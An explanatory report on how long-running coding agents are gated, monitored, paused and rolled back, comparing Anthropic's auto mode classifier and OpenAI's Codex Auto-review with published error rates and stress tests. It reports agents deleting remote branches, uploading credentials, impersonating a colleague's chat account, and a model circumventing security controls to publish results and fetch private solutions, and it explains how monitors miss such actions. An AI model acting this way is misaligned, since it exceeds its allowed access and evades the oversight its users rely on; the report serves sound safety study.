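# Monitoring, Pausing and Rolling Back Long-Running Coding Agents, and What These Controls Cost

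## How a long coding-agent run works and where controls attach

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in many small actions, now often for hours with nobody watching. Developers have built monitors that check single actions or whole runs, mechanisms that pause or stop a run, and checkpoints from which a person can undo work. These controls all attach to the simple loop through which the agent takes its actions.

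### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness sends the model a request containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and current permissions, and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do one thing, such as run a command or edit a file. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the call and its output to the earlier request, and sends everything again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

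Anthropic's developer guide to the same kind of loop gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls for the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. On the second pass, the model reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in plain text, and the loop ends. A long run repeats the same loop with far more passes. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

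Sources use the word "turn" differently. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls one request plus the tool executions that follow it a "step", and everything up to the return of control a "turn". Anthropic uses "turn" for a single step. Using "step" for the smaller unit and "run" for the larger one avoids the ambiguity.

Each request includes the conversation so far, so requests grow until they approach the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear at this point. An overnight run can go through compaction several times, though a five-minute run may never reach it.

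### The harness, the sandbox and the transcript

The model cannot run anything itself, and Joshi treats its reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness has a permission layer, a set of rules and checks that allow a requested call, refer it to a person or refuse it. A refusal does not end the run, because the harness gives the model a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

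The sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide for Codex users, explains that it fixes which files a command can change and whether the command can reach the network, while a separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing those limits. A permission rule checks only the text of a command, so it can't detect that "npm test", which runs a project's tests, might run scripts that delete a directory or contact a live service. The sandbox also constrains the processes that a command starts, including those scripts. However, Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

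The transcript is the stored record of every message, call and result. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company separated it from the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's hosted agents at first kept all three in a single container, an isolated environment on a server, and when the container failed, the session was lost. After the separation, a container failure appears to the model as a failed tool call. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the transcript and continues from the last event.

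Joshi says a harness should log any call with side effects before starting it, so that after a crash the record shows that the call may have run. Joshi's rules come from building one harness and observing others, so they are closer to an experienced builder's checklist than to a survey. By Joshi's own count, that harness met 11 of the 30 items and failed 14, and the other 5 were untested.

During a long run, compaction shortens the text the model receives, but a complete transcript keeps the original. A monitor with access to that transcript can check the agent's behaviour against an instruction that is no longer in the model's context.

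### An invented example: the overnight migration

The following case is invented, and its figures measure nothing. At ten in the evening a developer asks an agent to move a web service from an outdated framework to a new one. The service has 40 request handlers, pieces of code that each answer one kind of request. The run lasts eight hours and makes 1,000 tool calls, about one every 29 seconds. Of these calls 300 edit files, 12 push branches to the team's shared repository, and one, at twenty to five in the morning, changes the structure of the live database. The other 687 read, search, build or test. The developer comes back at six. (Eight hours is clock time here; a model's "time horizon" counts the time a skilled person would need for the task.)

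The longer a run, the more likely something goes wrong. If each call carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a serious mistake, a run of 50 calls would have about a 5% chance of at least one, and a run of 1,000 calls about a 63% chance. Real mistakes are hardly independent, since a wrong assumption at call 100 can affect the next 900 calls. The model may also forget its instructions as the run goes on. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), written after it had paused internal use of a long-running model, that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

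The developer also discovers errors later. If the agent makes an error at eleven in the evening, seven hours of further work follow before the developer sees it. Nobody is there to answer the agent's questions, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that asking for approval of every file write and shell command prevents a user from starting a large task and walking away. Joshi's remedy is for the harness to record whether anyone is watching and, if nobody is, to refuse immediately any call that would need approval, because the request would otherwise wait forever.

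### Where the controls attach

Suppose the migration agent is about to make its first branch push at midnight. An action gate checks the push command after the model's reply reaches the harness and before the command is executed. The gate can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier model to review each tool call for potentially destructive actions. OpenAI (2026) describes a narrower arrangement for its own staff's use of Codex, in which routine work inside the sandbox proceeds freely and a reviewing agent examines requests to cross the boundary, using the planned action and some recent context. Over the migration, a gate on every call would make 1,000 decisions, while a gate at the boundary would make 13, provided that the builds and tests stay inside the sandbox.

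A checkpoint belongs just before a change. Claude Code copies a file's contents before editing it and writes each message, tool call and result to a transcript on disk, so a user can later restore the files or return to an earlier point in the conversation. A checkpoint taken before a push would preserve the developer's workspace but not the shared repository.

A trajectory monitor attaches to the accumulating record and reads many calls together to catch sequences that are unacceptable even though each call looks ordinary. For example, the migration agent might read a configuration file containing a database password at one o'clock, write a helper script at two, and run the script as part of a test at three. A gate with only recent context could allow all three calls. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who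 then decides whether the work should continue.

A run can pause at a single tool call that needs approval, or between steps when a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes the approval process. The run records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a state from which it can resume. The application approves or rejects the pending call and continues the same run from that state. If the decision will take time, the application can store the state and load it later.

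Controls also differ in whether they hold an action until a check finishes. The OpenAI toolkit offers both options for checks on incoming requests. A blocking check finishes before the main agent starts, while a parallel check runs alongside the agent, which saves time but may waste the work done in the meantime. OpenAI recommends blocking where the cost or risk of starting is too high. The same choice applies to tool calls. If a parallel check on the migration takes two minutes, the agent runs about four more calls before the check finishes. That delay is a small nuisance if the flagged call edited a file, but if the call changed the live database, the check flags the change only after it has been made.

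Review after a run ends cannot stop any of the run's actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes after they ended. On that schedule, a verdict on the database change could come at half past six, nearly two hours late. It would still help the developer contain the damage, and it might prevent a repeat the next night.

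### Which effects can be undone

The harm from a late verdict depends on what the action did. Changes inside the workspace, such as edited files, are the easiest to reverse, because the harness can restore them from a checkpoint. Some changes outside the workspace allow compensation, which is a new action that offsets the old one. For example, someone can delete a pushed branch, or run another database change to give a renamed column its old name. The remaining effects are irreversible, such as a colleague having read a message or the deletion of rows that have no copy.

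The command alone does not determine which class an effect belongs to. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database. Deleted branches can be recovered if somebody still has the commits. The engineer can revoke the token, but that does not reverse anything someone has already done with it.

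The invented migration has the same ambiguity. The developer can delete a branch that the agent pushed, but the push may already have started an automatic build or sent emails to the team. Adding an empty column to the database is easy to reverse, but reversing the deletion of a full one means restoring a backup, which can lose whatever customers have entered since the backup was made. Anthropic says in its Claude Code guide that checkpoints cannot cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems, so users have to control those through permissions. In the migration, a check that holds the action is therefore most useful for the 12 pushes and the database change.

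### Two error rates

A gate can err by blocking an action the developer would have accepted or by allowing one the developer would have refused. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it allows. As another invented example, suppose that 980 of the 1,000 calls in the migration are acceptable and 20 are not, and that a gate sorts them as follows.

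| | Gate allows | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 980 acceptable calls | 931 | 49 |
| 20 unacceptable calls | 4 | 16 |

The false-positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%, and the false-negative rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. These rates are easy to misread because their denominators differ. Although the false-positive rate is only 5%, the gate blocks 65 calls and 49 of those blocks, about three in four, are mistaken. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because this gate handles 94.7% of calls correctly, while a gate that allowed every call would handle 98% correctly.

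Whether a false-positive rate is counted per run or per call matters as much. A trajectory monitor usually evaluates a run or a long stretch of one. With a 5% false-positive rate per run, a monitor raises a needless alarm on one clean night in twenty, whereas the same rate per call produces 49 needless blocks in a single night.

### Useful work

Error rates don't measure whether an overnight run produced what the developer wanted. A fuller measure of usefulness is accepted work per hour of machine time and per hour of human attention, where accepted work is what the responsible person keeps after review. Machine time is the full length of the run, including any waiting. Human attention covers writing the task, answering requests and reviewing the result. The two figures should be kept separate because a control can save machine time by using more human attention, or the reverse.

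Suppose the migration agent converts five handlers an hour and the developer accepts four in every five. An uninterrupted eight-hour night yields 32 accepted handlers, or 4 per machine hour. If the developer spent 30 minutes writing the task and 90 minutes reviewing all 40 handlers, the run yields 16 accepted handlers per hour of the developer's attention. If the midnight push requires approval and nobody is awake to give it, the run waits until six with 10 handlers converted, of which the developer accepts 8. Output falls to 1 accepted handler per machine hour. It also falls to about 9 per hour of attention, because the 30 minutes spent writing the task now produces fewer accepted handlers.

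Neither figure accounts for harm. A night that produced 32 good handlers and destroyed a customer table would still score 4 per machine hour, so damage has to be recorded separately. Controlling the push also doesn't have to reduce output. If the harness refused the push immediately and the agent kept its commits in the workspace, all 40 handlers could be ready for review at six, and the developer could push the branches that morning.

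## Checking each action before it runs

Coding agents usually combine fixed rules, human approval and model classifiers to check actions before they run. In Claude Code, fixed rules settle the tool calls they match. If a call matches no rule and carries some risk, it goes to the user or to a classifier model, depending on the permission mode.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule names a tool and, usually, a pattern of text in the call. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule asks the user to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. For example, if a company denies every command that starts with "aws" (Amazon's cloud tool), a developer can't add a rule to allow the harmless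 command that lists stored files.

Rules take little compute and are predictable, working the same at call 1,000 as at call 1. They are also crude. In the invented overnight migration, a rule against pushing would stop all 12 pushes, while a rule allowing it would let through a push that contained the database password. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers only the form of a command that the agent usually writes, and directs users to the sandbox for limits that must hold.

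Users also tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and attributes this to frustration with constant approval requests.

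### Asking a person

A permission prompt in Claude Code shows a short description of the action and the command itself. The user can approve the command once, approve it and save a rule for similar commands, or refuse. A saved rule for a shell command applies to later sessions in the same repository, so a hurried approval can affect later tasks. If the user refuses and types a reason, the agent takes it into account and continues, but if the user gives no reason, the agent's turn ends.

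Approval prompts often give the user little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs across products and finds that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line. File-change previews and written plans are more informative, but products show them only when asking the user to approve file edits or plans. Most approvals in practice are for single commands, which come with neither.

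Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That difference somewhat supports this, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another design. A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness either, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% of requests if 98% were acceptable. Testing whether users notice bad requests requires showing them some that are known to be bad.

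Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

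Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. By subtraction, auto mode and the testers both refused 137 commands and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than auto mode stopped alone.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before it could have had much effect. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the timing at random. Testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

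The 13.6% can't be assumed to apply to a developer's own work. The testers worked in an artificial environment, on projects that were not theirs, and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. A developer who recognises the name of a production server might do much better. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it while announcing that the product would become the default. Blocking every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the study.

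Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits. The sample also excludes every session that the safety systems failed to flag.

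It is still unclear why people approve dangerous requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier work on how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. It draws instead on research into browser warnings, where people paid less attention to the warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

Asking a human for approval more often can make oversight worse if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that it is safest to refer only some actions to a human, because each request uses up attention that a later one may need. As a rough illustration using the testers' figures, suppose a developer stays awake for the migration. If the harness asks only about the 12 pushes and the database change, the developer might catch 17% of the dangerous calls among those 13. If it asks about all 1,000 calls, the developer might catch 5% of the dangerous ones. The developer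 then catches more with the shorter list, provided that it includes at least about 30% of the dangerous calls.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview, then made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. According to its current documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic sorts calls into three tiers, and most never reach the classifier. The harness immediately allows the first tier, which covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and calls that match the user's own allow rules. It also allows the second tier, edits to files inside the project, because Anthropic reasons that developers can review them through version control, which records each change to the code. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests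 and changes to files elsewhere. In the migration, all 300 file edits would normally run without a classifier check.

Claude Code suspends a user's broad allow rules in auto mode because they would defeat this arrangement. Narrow rules, such as one allowing a particular test command, stay active. A narrow rule can still allow a command with a harmful argument that the rule's author did not foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this delays each command.

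The classifier has fixed instructions, including more than 20 rules for blocking irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security and interference with other people's work. It has to judge the real effect of a call, so a script the agent wrote earlier counts as part of the command that runs it. By default, it trusts the working directory and that directory's configured remote repositories, and users can add their company's other systems.

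Whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it are separate questions. A specific request from the user overrides some blocks but not others, such as those on sending out confidential data. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Under the current defaults, the classifier would let the migration agent make ordinary pushes to its own repository but would block the change to the live database unless the developer had specifically asked for it. A developer who wants to approve the pushes personally can add an ask rule, which produces a prompt even in auto mode.

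Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I've reviewed this", the classifier blocks pushes until a later message lifts the restriction. However, the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for restrictions that must hold.

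#### What the classifier receives

In Anthropic's original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's own prose because the agent might argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. The harness also removed tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, to keep the classifier from receiving any prompt injection in them, which is text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions.

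Anthropic compared this view with two alternatives. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it was worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. When it received only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The restricted view also hides where information came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection, but has since given the classifier a little more information. It now receives the project's standing instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any such work exists and sends the classifier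 the result. A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

#### Two stages and a limit on denials

The classifier checks each call in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a single yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Most calls pass the first stage, so they need only one short answer.

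Auto mode makes further checks when the agent delegates work to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the task. The classifier examines the assignment before the subagent starts, because inside the subagent the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user. It then checks the subagent's actions during the run and reviews all of the work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

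When the classifier blocks a call, the refusal includes a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, so after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to retry. After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An overnight run can then be stuck until morning. In runs with no user interface, Claude Code originally ended the process after that many denials. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

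### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and its false-negative rates on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | False positives, ordinary calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
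| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut mistaken blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but raised missed overeager actions from about 3 to about 9 in 52. A long run would be hard to complete without the second stage. Suppose that 250 of the migration's builds and tests reach the classifier, along with the 12 pushes and the database change. If the published rates applied to those 263 calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 22 and exceed the limit of 20 denials. With both stages, the expected number of wrong blocks is about one.

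The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%. Nine misses in 52 actions give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, and that interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched all prompts off, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews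 every action carefully.

### The Apollo exercise

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for failures in the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

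Apollo retested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks make this better evidence than a retest on known attacks alone, since improvement on them can't come from memorisation. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected the false-positive rate, and a classifier can catch more attacks simply by blocking more actions. Anthropic also cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

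Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) is short, gives no error rates and concentrates on design problems. One is when a gate should block a risky change. Blocking it when the agent writes it may stop work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to intervene. Another problem is how to obtain informed consent from a user whose task runs for days. Apollo also describes a trade-off in what to show the monitor, since more context helps it decide but adds cost, delay and exposure to injection. Anthropic's fix is a compromise that adds specific facts but still withholds the raw results of tool calls.

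### An independent stress test

The least favourable result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for operations work, which asked the agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they covered and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other jobs had similar names and some belonged to other people. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to act on.

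The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 state-changing actions. Another Claude model judged each against the policy. A human who checked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would change the main result by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| | Unsafe actions | Allowed anyway | Safe actions | Blocked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
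| 160 that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The 81.0% false-negative rate has a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The rate is far above the top of the range for Anthropic's 17%, so Anthropic's small sample can't explain the difference.

A modest part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never checked. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project, so editing a record counted as changing the job or stored file itself. In a project that contains only source code, such an edit usually has no effect until someone runs or releases the code. Ji and colleagues point out, however, that some real projects keep live configuration in files, and the reasoning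 behind the exemption is weaker for those projects. Leaving out the unchecked edits lowers the miss rate to 70.3%, still about four times Anthropic's figure.

The mix of actions matters more. Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the overall miss rate would be 37 out of 58, or 64%. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had noticed and objected to, and the danger is often visible in the command, as with a force push. In the stress test, a forbidden deletion could differ from a permitted one only in a name.

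To tell the two deletions apart, the classifier would need ownership information for each item, which was in the tool results that it doesn't receive. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide group. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats bulk operations as suspicious without checking whether each target is authorised, though they warn that differences between the tasks account for part of the trend. The missing ownership information also causes false alarms. From test systems to live systems, the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

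Ji and colleagues present their result as a sign that the gate's accuracy depends on the workload, and they don't dispute Anthropic's measurement. That seems right, but slightly too generous to auto mode. Two of the four tasks closely resemble incidents that Anthropic says auto mode would block. In one, an agent asked to clean up old branches deleted remote ones, and in the other, an agent asked to cancel a job guessed which job the user meant. The classifier checked every action in the branch task and still allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe ones. Developers have some reason to expect results near Anthropic's figure when they give precise instructions about a private codebase, but they should expect much worse when they give vague instructions about shared systems.

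The gate made little difference across whole tasks. The agent safely completed 38 of 128 requests (29.7%) with all permission checks off and 42 (32.8%) in auto mode. With one run per request, a difference of four could easily be chance. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the default classifier model and the information it receives.

Auto mode is hard for outsiders to test because Anthropic doesn't release the source. *Ajar* (2026) had to measure it inside Claude Code and could score only the calls that the agent made. In a scenario about updating a rent, auto mode allowed the correct call and blocked the two incorrect ones that the agent made. When the researchers put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This fits the rule that a specific request from the user counts as authorisation, and it means a tester's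 wording can change the measured error rate.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, is an agent that reviews requests to cross the Codex sandbox boundary, such as a command that needs network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, these requests would otherwise wait for a person. Auto-review doesn't widen the main agent's permissions. Users can have the main agent ask before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never.

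The reviewer is a Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. Its compact record of the session typically includes the results of relevant tool calls and the agent's visible messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also do read-only lookups, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could check who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But the extra information may include text planted by an attacker or slanted explanations from the agent, which Anthropic's design keeps from its classifier.

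After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. OpenAI's Auto-review ends the agent's turn after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's auto mode also pauses after 3 consecutive denials, but its other limit is 20 denials in total, which a run of several days could reach through occasional mistaken blocks. Auto-review also lets the user approve a single retry of the exact action it denied, though the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it.

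Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. The proportions depend heavily on how the sandbox is set up, and OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox boundary first.

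OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's miss rate was 17%, but the two rates can't be used to rank the products because OpenAI generated its test cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. The false-positive figures aren't comparable either. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of boundary requests that users had approved, which implies that it wrongly denied about 0.9% if the users were right. If users had approved some requests carelessly, some of those denials were correct.

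The one direct comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Much of that gap comes from the models rather than the gates, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode off. Auto-review made a large difference on GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. The tests used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without either company's own browser safeguards. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

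OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a security guarantee. Its testers were sometimes able to mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make requests that each look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. They look to other kinds of monitoring to address that risk, including monitors that read the model's reasoning.

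## Monitoring the whole run

An action gate checks one call at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from several calls together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

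Administrators are allowed to rename accounts, and agents often send questions to colleagues. A gate that checked only the agent's permissions could have allowed both actions. Detecting the problem requires comparing the actions with the task and with each other, which is what a trajectory monitor is for.

A run can go wrong because the agent crosses a limit that its user or company set, or because it makes a mistake and builds on it for hours. OpenAI has written the most about monitoring for crossed limits, while academic researchers have measured how early a monitor can detect mistakes.

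### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built its trajectory monitor after problems during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's July 2026 account describes two incidents. In one, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model made one. In the other, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. In both cases, it got around a security control that had blocked it.

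Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission when the sandbox blocked them, but the new one kept trying for an hour. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries drew on its method.

In the second incident, the model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get past the control. A monitor that read those statements alongside the actions would have had strong evidence of the attempt.

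OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and made it easier for users to see what a session had done. It also added the monitor, which checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When the monitor suspends a session and alerts the user, a person makes the final decision, as at a permission prompt. Alerts should be much rarer than prompts, which may help users judge them, but OpenAI doesn't report how well users did.

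To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged every miss low-severity. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated these incidents by their outcome, the low ratings were partly due to luck.

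The replay is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of replays. It also acknowledges that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and OpenAI could not rebuild each environment exactly. Some of the difference between the original runs and the replays could therefore have nothing to do with the monitor. The test also used incidents that OpenAI had already studied while designing the safeguards. It would have helped to know where in a run violations occurred and how many runs contained any. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers report both, since averages can hide rare but severe chains of actions.

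OpenAI restored limited access after the test. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, though it would presumably have relied mainly on its own monitoring to find any. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were common enough to need attention.

### What the monitor reads, and how often

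The simplest input for a monitor is the transcript of actions and results, which any harness can supply. The transcript should include the harness's own events. Wang and colleagues found that in one public collection, 26 of 58 failed runs had crashed when a model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A monitor that mistook that answer for an agent's work would attribute the failure to the wrong part of the system.

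A monitor can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes for itself before it acts. Some monitors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each piece of text. A small classifier can learn to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany unwanted behaviour. Activations are normally available only to whoever runs the model, so a company that builds a harness around another company's model usually can't use them.

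OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that combines these inputs. OpenAI published the paper in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Activation classifiers run on every token (a word or word fragment) the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are more capable and more expensive at each level. The investigators check tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

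Escalating only flagged calls costs less than investigating every call, but it misses more harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector costs 1 unit per call and a full investigation costs 100. Investigating all 1,000 calls of the overnight migration would cost 100,000 units. Running the detector on every call and investigating the 2% it flags would cost 3,000 units, with 1,000 for detection and 2,000 for the 20 investigations. If the detector flags 90% of harmful calls and the investigator confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Even a perfect investigator could not raise this above 90%, because it never examines calls the detector did not flag. The detector should therefore err toward flagging too much, as the first stage of Anthropic's auto mode does.

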